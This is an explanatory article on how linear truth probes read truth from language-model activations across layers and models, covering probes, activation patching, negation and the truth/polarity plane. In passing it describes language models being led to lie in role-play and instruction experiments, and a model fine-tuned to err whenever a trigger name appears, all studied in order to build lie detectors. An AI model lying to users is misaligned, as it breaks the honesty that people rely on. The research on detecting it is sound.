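# How Linear Truth Representations Vary Across the Layers and Models of Language Models

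## How a probe reads truth from one layer of a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Since about 2022, researchers have found that these activations often differ in a regular way between true and false sentences. In many models the difference is linear, meaning that the space of possible activations contains a "truth direction", with true statements toward one end and false ones toward the other. A simple classifier called a probe can then sort statements by truth from the activations alone. How well this works depends on where in the network the activations come from, on the model, and on the kind of statement.

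### From a sentence to a vector

A language model first splits a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This statement has about eight tokens, and the last is the period. An embedding step turns each token into a vector of fixed length, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use this example in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and work mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

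Each layer has two parts. An attention mechanism brings in information from other tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer does not replace the vector it receives. As Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, lay out, it adds its output to it:

x(after layer l) = x(after layer l − 1) + output of layer l

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, but researchers can also read the vector after any earlier layer. Some sources number the first layer 0 and others number it 1, so "layer 12" in two papers can mean two neighboring layers. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers gives a depth fraction, which helps compare models of different sizes. For example, layer 12 of 32 has a depth fraction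 of 0.375.

The choice of token also matters. In most current models attention runs only backward, so the vector over "Paris" cannot reflect the word "France" later in the statement. The vector over the closing period can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, supported this choice with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which of them change the answer. They found one influential group of activations over the statement's last word and its closing punctuation. Marks and Tegmark preferred the punctuation because activations over the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" together whether true or not.

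The Paris statement has now become a single vector h: the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream over the period, after one chosen layer.

### From a vector to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, one first subtracts m, the average activation over the training statements, and then squeezes the score s into a probability p that the statement is true:

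s = w · (h − m)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose vectors had three numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), m = (1, 0, 0.5) and w = (1.5, −0.5, 2). Then h − m = (1, −1, 0) and the score is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2. This gives a p of about 0.88, so the probe would label the statement true.

The weights w come from labeled examples. Poulis and colleagues have 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and fit the probe on 1,116. Logistic regression, the usual method, adjusts w step by step so that p rises for true statements and falls for false ones. The resulting vector w is the truth direction at that layer, and each layer has its own.

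A second method needs no fitting at all. Average the activations of the true statements (m₁), average those of the false ones (m₀), and subtract:

d = m₁ − m₀

This is the mean-difference direction, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean direction. They proposed it because logistic regression can miss the truth direction. Truth may lie along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as the length of the city's name, along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the unrelated feature, because that separates the training statements more cleanly. The tilted vector classifies well but no longer points along truth. The mean difference does not tilt, provided the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark restore this tilt for classification by multiplying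 by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the coordinates vary together within each class). In their tests, the two methods classified about equally well.

Researchers compare the directions found by two methods, or at two layers, by computing their cosine similarity, which is the dot product w · d divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Even a modest cosine can be meaningful in high dimensions, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a paper on how models represent reasoning versus memorization, reports an average cosine of about 0.85 over 28 layers between the mean-difference direction and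 the weights of a trained probe. This corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, so the directions are similar but not identical. The agreement was above 0.95 in the earliest layers and lowest near layer 15. Truth directions may not follow the same pattern, but this result suggests that the choice of method could matter more at some depths than at others.

### Scoring the probe

The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three true statements score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three false ones score 1, −1 and −2. Of the nine pairs of one true and one false statement, the true statement scores higher in all but the pair 0.5 and 1, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

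An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones. Reversing the sign of every score in the example, for instance, gives an AUROC of 1/9. A probe with an AUROC near 0 separates true from false almost perfectly but ranks them backwards, so the activations do contain the distinction. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false", but the AUROC does not, so a probe with a good AUROC can have poor accuracy because its cutoff is badly placed.

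A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing which statements produced it. In-domain performance is the score on held-out examples of the type the probe was trained on, such as the 478 city statements that Poulis and colleagues set aside. Transfer is the score on another type, such as statements with "not" in them, where probes have often failed. A common intermediate design keeps the sentence form similar but changes the topic. Bürger and colleagues, for example, fit their directions on all topics but one and test on the topic left out. Standards for success also vary. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count any transfer AUROC above 0.5 as generalization. This is a low standard, so a claim that a probe "generalizes" should be reported with its score.

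### Comparing layers

One way to pick a layer does without a probe. The variance ratio compares how far apart the true and false averages lie with how widely the statements scatter around them. With m as the overall mean and v₁ and v₀ as the variances within the true and the false class, Poulis and colleagues write it as

R = (‖m₁ − m‖² + ‖m₀ − m‖²) / (v₁ + v₀)

where ‖·‖² is the squared difference averaged over all coordinates. Take a model with one coordinate and two layers. At layer A the true statements have the values 1 and 3, the false ones −3 and −1. The class means are 2 and −2, the overall mean is 0, each class has variance 1, and R = (4 + 4)/(1 + 1) = 4. At layer B the true statements have 0 and 12, the false ones −12 and 0. The means, 6 and −6, are three times as far apart, but each class has variance 36, and R = (36 + 36)/(36 + 36) = 1. Layer A wins.

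Bürger and colleagues read the layer with the highest ratio, which was layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B. Bao and colleagues did the same for Llama-3.1-8B and also arrived at layer 12. A weakness of this method is that it averages over thousands of coordinates, most of which may have nothing to do with truth, while a probe can pick out the one direction that does. For one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", Poulis and colleagues found a truth direction at layer 25 that carries about 1 percent of the variance in the activations, yet the probe still separates right from wrong sums well. They also found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks.

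A layer sweep is more thorough. It trains and tests a probe at every layer, or at every second or fourth one, and plots the score against the layer number. A single pass through the model yields the vectors for all layers, so the extra computation is mostly for fitting small probes. A typical curve starts low, climbs and levels off. The climb marks the depth by which truth has become linearly readable for that type of statement. The later layers on the plateau may not process truth any further, since the residual stream can simply carry the information forward. Some curves are nearly flat. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the mean-difference direction already has an AUROC of 0.992 at the first layer and reaches 1 by about layer 18, which gives almost no reason to prefer one layer over another. A sweep can also plot transfer, or the cosine similarity between the directions at different layers,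 and these curves may look quite different from the in-domain one.

The first papers on truth probes chose where to read the model much more roughly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, read the last token at the last layer "for simplicity". Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses no labels. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", then looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident probabilities adding up to 1. When they tested every second layer in six models, middle layers beat the last one in two of them, T5 and UnifiedQA. In UnifiedQA, a prefix of wrong answers cut the method's accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 percent when it read the decoder, which produces the output, but did not reduce accuracy when it read the encoder, which takes in the text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023),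 in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that the last layer mainly handles the next token and the early layers mainly handle low-level features of the input, so they tried five layers from the middle to the end of two 32-layer models. Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe, and they tested it on topics absent from its training. The best layer differed between the models. For OPT-6.7b, it also moved from layer 20 to layer 28 when they tested on 245 sentences that the model had written, and they said they had no good guess why.

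| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7b, dataset statements | LLAMA2-7b, dataset statements | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | **83.0%** | 55.7% |
| 20 | **71.0%** | 80.6% | 60.3% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% | 61.3% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% | **63.6%** |
| last | 64.5% | 71.1% | 61.9% |

*Accuracy of the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained at each layer; the best value in each column is in bold.*

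For LLAMA2-7b, the best layer was also the earliest one tested, so an even earlier layer may work better. But in early work, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) probed the final layer of GPT2-XL and GPT-J and noted no substantial differences in accuracy when they used other layers (*Cognitive Dissonance*).

### What "truth" means in these experiments

In nearly all of this work, truth means agreement with a gold label, the "true" or "false" that researchers assigned to each statement beforehand. Marks and Tegmark restrict the word to the factuality of simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements. This sense of truth is narrower than belief or honesty. Bao and colleagues describe an ideal probe as one that detects whether the model believes a text, but a test against gold labels can only show whether the probe agrees with the labels, which differ from the model's beliefs wherever the model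 has a fact wrong.

A probe may also predict the right labels from a feature other than truth, such as how likely the text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, the log probability of a statement about cities correlates with its truth at 0.85, so a probe that tracked likelihood would do well on these statements. Marks and Tegmark therefore built a control set of nonfactual texts that end in either a likely or an unlikely token, to check whether a direction that separates these texts also separates true statements from false ones.

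Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe, which has thousands of weights, could separate true statements from false ones even if the model had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations for statements about animals. The AUROCs on held-out statements were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights. So the separation comes from what the model learned in training, at least for these statements.

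Liu and colleagues point out that a probe's success or failure does not show whether the model relies on the feature being probed. On CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims, a probe on GPT-J was right 71.0 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 50.4 percent of the time. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that linear probes could usually still recover the models' knowledge, especially in middle layers. To find out whether a model uses a direction that a probe can read, an experimenter has to change the activations and watch the output.

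## Finding the layer by patching in the LLaMA-2 models

Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment of this kind to decide where to read the model. They used LLaMA-2, Meta's family of language models, in versions with about 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In 2023 researchers disagreed about what truth probes detect. Levinstein and Herrmann had pointed out that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not", so the classifiers may have learned something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark responded by using simpler statements, testing causally where to look, and comparing model sizes.

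### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one place and have different correct answers. Marks and Tegmark's first prompt opens with two labeled examples, a true statement about Tokyo marked "TRUE" and a false one about Hanoi marked "FALSE". It ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the model has to predict the next word. The second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true.

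1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the residual stream vector for every token at every layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer put in the saved Toronto vector.
3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual from the altered vector, and record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word.
4. Repeat this for every combination of token and layer.

Suppose the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE a probability of 0.8 on the Chicago prompt. The difference in natural log probability is −2.08. If swapping one vector changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the difference becomes 0.69, a shift of 2.77 toward TRUE. If the difference stays near −2.08, the swapped vector doesn't matter for this answer, at least on its own.

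In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of influential vectors. One is over the name of the city, and another is over "Canada" and the period after it. The last group already contains the model's answer. When they applied the model's output step directly to these vectors, the top candidates were words like "true" and "TRUE".

A vector can influence the model's answer without storing whether the statement is true. Swapping a vector in the group over the city name changes the answer, but that vector cannot hold the truth of the statement, because "Canada" comes later and attention runs only backward. It probably just holds the identity of the city. The vectors over "Canada" and the period come late enough to combine the city with the country. Since they also influence the answer, Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that they store whether the statement is true. The swap cannot prove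 this, because the Toronto and Chicago vectors differ in everything that follows from the change of city, not only in truth. They treated the hypothesis as a starting point for probing, and later supported it by adding truth directions to these same vectors and changing the model's answers.

### Why layer 15

The influential vectors over the end of the statement span several layers. Marks and Tegmark read the vectors over the period in the last of these layers, which is layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. This gives a depth fraction of 0.375, the same as for layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, which Bürger and colleagues chose by computing the variance ratio. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but it is somewhat reassuring that such different methods led to a similar depth.

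According to an earlier version of the paper, the last layer of the group was used because it probably carries the most developed representation of truth. That version is about LLaMA-13B, from the previous generation of models, where the group ran from layer 7 to layer 13. Unlike the final version, which starts with patching, it first visualizes and probes the activations at layer 13, then describes the patching experiment as a justification for using that layer.

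Layer 15, the upper end of the group, probably marks the depth by which later tokens have copied the relevant information from the period through attention. Beyond that layer, changing the vector over the period no longer affects the answer. The information may still be there, though, so a probe could keep working at the same token many layers later.

### The datasets and the control for plausibility

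Marks and Tegmark wanted statements simple enough that the models would very likely have learned whether each one was true. Each of their own datasets has a fixed template and topic, but the datasets differ a lot from one another.

| Dataset | Content | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | the same, with "not" | 1,496 |
| Spanish–English | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." | 354 |
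| Negated Spanish–English | the same, with "not" | 354 |
| Larger than | "x is larger than y." | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | "x is smaller than y." | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 |
| Companies | claims about companies, from Azaria and Mitchell | 1,200 |
| Common claims | varied claims that GPT-3 wrote and people labeled | 4,450 |
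| Counterfact | varied factual claims from earlier work | 31,960 |
| Likely | nonfactual text with a likely or unlikely last token | 10,000 |

*The datasets of Marks and Tegmark. Companies, common claims and Counterfact come from other researchers and are messier.*

The authors put much of their work into removing shortcuts a probe could use. For each city, they drew a false country with probability proportional to how often that country appears in the true statements, so that a probe couldn't do well by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so both halves are true half of the time. In the disjunctions, the probability is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, which also makes half of the compound statements true.

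The main concern was that a probe might learn plausibility instead of truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log probability is 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish statements. Negation makes the correlation negative, at −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated Spanish statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is still France, which makes the statement false. A probe that had learned only plausibility from the city statements should therefore tend to rank false negated statements above true ones.

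The "likely" dataset also tests whether the truth probes are only detecting plausible text. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each one with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to detect improbable endings, with no information about truth. Such probes failed to classify true and false statements accurately, so a direction for plausible text cannot account for the success of the truth probes. However, the passages are fragments of things like market reports and programming questions. The model may represent plausibility differently in such text than in a short sentence about a city, and a probe could fail for that reason. The negated statements don't have this problem, and together the two controls make a fairly strong case that plausibility is not the whole explanation.

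They don't separate truth from closely related properties. The statements are all uncontroversial, and the authors acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" here.

### From surface features to a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark mostly used principal component analysis to compare the three model sizes. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the true and false labels. If true and false statements separate along the first two directions, truth must account for a good part of the variation. Marks and Tegmark saw this clear separation in the 13B and 70B models within their own datasets.

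The sizes differ most visibly when "larger than" and "smaller than" statements appear in the same plot:

- LLaMA-2-7B groups the statements by surface features, such as whether they contain the token "eighty".
- LLaMA-2-13B separates true from false in both datasets, but along opposite directions. The end that is true for "larger than" is false for "smaller than".
- LLaMA-2-70B separates both along a common direction.

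Marks and Tegmark explain the pattern with two competing features. One is truth, or something close to it, and the other correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. For number comparisons, a feature like "the first number is larger" would behave this way, since it makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

A small calculation shows how much can follow from the relative strength of the two features. Put truth on one axis, with strength a, and the competing feature on a second axis at right angles to it, with strength b. True "larger than" statements then lie at (a, b) and false ones at (−a, −b). True "smaller than" statements lie at (a, −b) and false ones at (−a, b). The mean-difference directions of the two datasets are (2a, 2b) and (2a, −2b), and their cosine similarity is

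cos = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

With a = 1 and b = 3, the cosine is −0.8, so the directions are nearly opposite, as in the 13B model. With a = 3 and b = 1, it is 0.8, which is closer to the 70B model. When the two strengths are equal, it is 0. A model can represent truth in all of these cases even if the directions that separate its datasets are very different. Training on both datasets together helps because the mean difference over the combined data is (2a, 0), so the competing feature cancels out.

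"The Geometry of Truth" concludes that small models represent surface features of text, while larger ones represent increasingly abstract concepts, potentially including truth. It more tentatively suggests that something similar happens across the layers of a single model. In LLaMA-2-13B, the axis that separates true from false city statements and the one that does so for negated city statements start out opposite, then become perpendicular, and finally align.

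The plots of LLaMA-2-7B show that truth is not a prominent feature of number comparisons in the plotted activations, but they don't rule out a usable truth direction. A direction can carry very little of the variance and still separate true from false statements well, as Poulis and colleagues later found for sums. Principal component analysis would miss such a direction if other features, like the presence of "eighty", varied more. Probes could test whether a usable direction exists.

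### Transfer in the three sizes

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on cities alone, on cities with their negations, on "larger than" alone, and on "larger than" with "smaller than". They tested each probe on all eleven true/false datasets in all three models, using the token and layer they had chosen by patching. As baselines, they used probes trained on "likely" text and the model's own answers to a prompt with a few examples. They used a probe trained on the test dataset itself as a rough upper bound.

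Probes transferred better in the larger models, and model size mattered more than the choice between logistic regression, the mean difference and Contrast-Consistent Search. The earlier plots of the 13B model are consistent with this. The first principal component of the city statements in that model, a direction found without labels, also separates true from false statements in the comparison datasets, the Spanish translations and two of the messier datasets.

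Less knowledge alone probably doesn't explain why the smaller model transfers worse, since the statements were chosen to be easy for the models. The cutoff between "true" and "false" could explain part of the difference. The earlier version of the paper notes that many of its training sets left the best cutoff undetermined.

Marks and Tegmark changed their claims because of these results. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, they say without qualification that language models linearly represent truth, and that the mean difference generalizes better than other methods. In the final abstract, they limit the first claim to models "at sufficient scale" and say that the mean difference generalizes as well as other methods. The scale condition rests on three models from one family. These models differ in depth and width as well as parameter count, and Marks and Tegmark tested transfer at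 one layer in each, so a more general direction could exist at another layer of LLaMA-2-7B. The section on models without a consistent truth direction covers later tests of LLaMA-2-7B that bear on this possibility.

### What the footnote about layers covers

Marks and Tegmark say in a footnote that their qualitative results are "insensitive to choice of layer" from the early-middle to the late-middle layers. The footnote belongs to the section with the plots, and it supports the claim that true and false statements separate visibly at many middle layers. It doesn't give transfer scores for other layers or show whether adding a direction would change the model's answers equally well at each of them, so the choice of layer may still matter for those results.

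The plot that shows city statements and their negations separating at right angles is also an exception. It uses layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B instead of layer 15, because the two axes have aligned by layer 15. These layers are only three apart, and both are in the middle of the model. The separation also emerges at later layers for conjunctions than for simple statements. The safest reading is that whether true and false statements separate doesn't depend much on the layer within this range, but the relation between the directions of different datasets can depend on it heavily.

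*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) argues that a method built on one layer cannot use differences that develop over many layers. It gives a model the correct and the incorrect one-token answer to the same query and measures five quantities at every layer, including the accuracy of a linear probe and the distribution of attention. It reports such differences in three models, including LLaMA-2-13B. Patching tests every layer before one is chosen, but the probe that follows still uses only that layer.

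### Patching as a way to choose a layer

Unlike a probe, patching shows whether the model's answer depends on the activations at a given place. What a patching result proves depends on the direction of the copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to the method, distinguishes between activations that are sufficient to restore a behavior and activations that are necessary to maintain it. Marks and Tegmark copied from the true prompt into the false one, so their result shows that a single vector from the Toronto run is sufficient to move the answer toward TRUE. Testing whether that vector is necessary for the model to answer TRUE would require copying the Chicago vector into the Toronto run.

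Patching one pair of prompts takes little computation. Tokens before the city have identical vectors in both runs, so only the nine tokens from the city to the final colon need testing. Over 40 layers this makes 360 runs, fewer than the 1,496 needed to collect activations for all the city statements. But each further pair adds another 360 runs, so 50 pairs take 18,000, while a single run per statement is enough to train probes at all layers. Patching also requires pairs of statements that differ at only one point and a model that can answer the question in the prompt, whereas a probe needs only labeled statements.

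The results also depend on how the effect is measured. The earlier version of the paper used the difference between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE, and the final version uses the difference between their logarithms. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends a logarithmic measure because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Suppose TRUE and FALSE are the only possible answers, and two swaps each raise the log difference by 2. If the first starts from −4, the probability of TRUE rises from 0.02 to 0.12. If the second starts from −1, it rises from 0.27 to 0.73. A plot of probabilities would make the second swap look much more important, and could put the edge of a group at the wrong layer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric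 and method can change the conclusions. It recommends replacing a word with a comparable one, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto.

The largest uncertainty comes from the prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises testing a range of prompts, since each gives different information. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) used patching alongside probing on LLaMA-2-70b-chat after instructing the model to lie. The layers that matter for following such an instruction need not be the ones that matter for judging a plain statement. Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by patching with one prompt about cities and one about Spanish words, both of which include solved examples that lead the model to judge truth. They then used that layer under a different condition, reading the activations of bare statements with no examples so that the model would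 not be primed to consider truth.

In the 7B and 13B models, patching with either the city prompt or the Spanish prompt singled out the punctuation at the end of the statement. In LLaMA-2-70B, only patching with the city prompt did. Patching that model with the Spanish prompt alone would have given no reason to examine the activations at the period, although true and false Spanish statements separate clearly there.

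## Negated statements, where the truth direction turns between layers

The facts needed to tell "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Japan" are also enough to classify the same statements with "not" added. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes that work on affirmative statements also work on negated ones. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model with 60 layers, and trained it on affirmative statements about six topics. They then tested it on a seventh topic, scientific facts, and on negations of such facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

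| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negated statements in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

*Accuracy of the classifiers that Levinstein and Herrmann trained at three late layers.*

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give about 50 percent. The classifiers did worse than that at all three layers, and at two of the three when the negated statements were about companies. Reversing every label would turn an accuracy of 37 percent into 63 percent, so the classifiers had apparently learned a feature that correlates with "true" in affirmative statements and with "false" in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth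 itself. Bao and colleagues later questioned this, suggesting that success on negation depends more on the model than on the probe.

### Two directions at one layer

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation that keeps a truth direction and adds a second direction. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, at layer 12. Their statements cover six topics (cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and scientific facts), each in an affirmative and a negated version.

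They give each statement two labels. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity label p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They then approximate the activation vector h as

h ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here μ is the average vector for that topic and polarity, so it includes whatever the word "not" adds to every negated statement. True statements lie further along the general truth direction t_G than false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, this order holds for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. Ordinary least squares finds the two vectors that give the closest approximation over all training statements.

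| Statement | τ | p | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, behaves like a feature for whether the two names in a statement belong together. In the table, it has a plus sign whenever the statement mentions Paris with France, and a minus sign whenever it mentions Paris with Japan. Its name might suggest that it only registers the word "not", but such a direction would have the same value for every affirmative statement and so couldn't separate true ones from false ones. Marks and Tegmark had already proposed a feature like this, called "close association", to explain why negated statements separate along a different axis.

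Bürger and colleagues tested the directions on topics left out of the fitting. The AUROC of t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while that of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Because both directions separate true from false affirmative statements, a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two. On negated statements, the t_P component shifts the probe's scores toward the wrong label.

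They also tested whether two directions are enough. For each topic and polarity, they averaged the true and false statements separately, which removes most variation unrelated to truth, and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. For affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60 percent of this truth-related variance. With negated statements included, two components together explained more than 60 percent. These two components nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" didn't produce a clear third component.

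A probe can also use information outside these two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, true and false city statements were still linearly separable, but the direction that separated them failed on other topics. So each topic seems to have its own features that track truth, and a probe trained only on cities will also pick up the city-specific ones.

Bürger and colleagues used t_G to build a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It scores a statement along t_G and along a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to the two scores. The second score is needed because the best cutoff between true and false is different for affirmative and negated statements. On unseen topics, TTPD was right 93.9 percent of the time, about the same as ordinary logistic regression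 at 94.6 percent. It did much better than logistic regression on replies that the model wrote in role-play scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie, with 93.8 percent against 79 percent. That test used 104 replies from one model, which the first author had sorted by hand into clear lies and clear truths.

For number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", true and false statements separate along t_G but not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't treat every statement as affirmative or negated, so they describe the plane by t_G and t_P rather than by one truth direction for each polarity.

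### What happens at the other layers

All of these results come from a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later release than the Llama 3 model above, and tested it on the negated versions. At layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated city statements is about 0, so it ranks almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. The in-domain score doesn't reveal this failure, because by layer 8 the probe is nearly perfect on held-out city statements. In the middle layers, the probe transfers well to negated statements.

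Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at each layer. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 of it and t_G only about 0.09. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, t_P's share is declining and t_G explains more.

Marks and Tegmark saw a rotation in LLaMA-2-13B that fits the same pattern. The two datasets' axes were opposite in earlier layers, perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned by layer 15. They suggested that the model first computes something like close association and later gives more weight to an abstract feature that correlates with truth in both datasets.

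### One formula for the three patterns

The equation of Bürger and colleagues can produce inverted, perpendicular and aligned axes just by changing the strengths of its two parts. Let a be the length of t_P and b the length of t_G, and assume that the two vectors are at right angles. Subtracting the false position from the true one in the table of Paris statements gives the mean-difference direction for each polarity:

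affirmative: d_A = 2(t_G + t_P)

negated: d_N = 2(t_G − t_P)

Their dot product is 4(b² − a²), because the cross terms cancel. Each has a squared length of 4(a² + b²), so the cosine similarity is

cos(d_A, d_N) = (b² − a²) / (a² + b²)

This is the formula from the number comparisons in LLaMA-2, with b now standing for truth and a for the competing feature.

The variance shares allow a rough calculation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The variance of the averaged activations along each direction is proportional to the square of that direction's strength, so the shares can stand in for a² and b²:

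- Layer 7: (0.09 − 0.38) / (0.09 + 0.38) ≈ −0.6
- Layer 12: (0.33 − 0.33) / (0.33 + 0.33) = 0

The directions for affirmative and negated statements would thus be about 128 degrees apart at layer 7, perpendicular at layer 12, and less than 90 degrees apart at layer 16.

These values are illustrative rather than measured. The two directions leave more than half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 unexplained, and about a third at layer 12. Some of the remainder is probably specific to one topic, so the cosine for city statements alone could be quite different. The assumption that t_G and t_P are perpendicular matters less, because without it the dot product of d_A and d_N is still 4(b² − a²), and only the lengths of d_A and d_N change. The sign of the cosine still depends only on whether t_G or t_P is longer.

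A cosine of −0.6 can produce an AUROC near 0, because the AUROC also depends on how widely the statements scatter. Suppose that the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in every class, and that its AUROC on affirmative statements is 0.999. Its AUROC on negated statements is then about 0.03 at a cosine of −0.6, 0.5 at a cosine of 0, and 0.94 at a cosine of 0.5. A probe that separates its own dataset cleanly can therefore go from almost fully inverted to fairly accurate on negated statements while the angle changes by less than 70 degrees. This would explain why transfer to negated statements recovers over just a few layers.

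The formula describes how two directions relate within one layer, so it allows t_G and t_P themselves to change between layers, and they probably do. If only their strengths changed, the affirmative directions at layers 7 and 12 would have a cosine of about 0.95 with each other. But Poulis and colleagues report that the probes from early layers point in different directions and that only the later ones resemble each other.

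Adding the two mean differences, d_A and d_N, cancels t_P and leaves 4t_G, while subtracting d_N from d_A gives 4t_P. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes both directions this way for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, after writing each fact as true and false versions of an affirmative and a negated statement. Pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements also cancels t_P, just as pooling the two kinds of number comparison cancels their competing feature.

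The cancellation depends on the balance between affirmative and negated statements, which may be why adding negated statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added 550 negated company statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones. In a pooled mean difference with these proportions, t_P would keep about 93 percent of its original weight. Their classifier was a neural network, so this calculation is only a guide, but any method would gain little from dropping t_P when 97 percent of the training statements are affirmative.

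### Is the plane a property of truth or a stage in the computation?

Bürger and colleagues call the two-dimensional representation universal because they found it in several models. Poulis and colleagues reply that it seems to reflect a transition in the model's processing, "rather than a universal property of truth directions". The disagreement is partly about what "universal" means. The first claim is about different models and the second is about different layers of the same model, so both could be correct.

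Bürger and colleagues found a similar plane in five other models: LLaMA2-13B-chat (layer 14), Mistral-7B-Instruct (layer 13), Gemma-7B-Instruct (layer 16), Gemma-2-27B-Instruct (about layer 20), and the base version of Llama 3 8B (layer 12). A quirk of one model or of instruction tuning can't explain all of these results.

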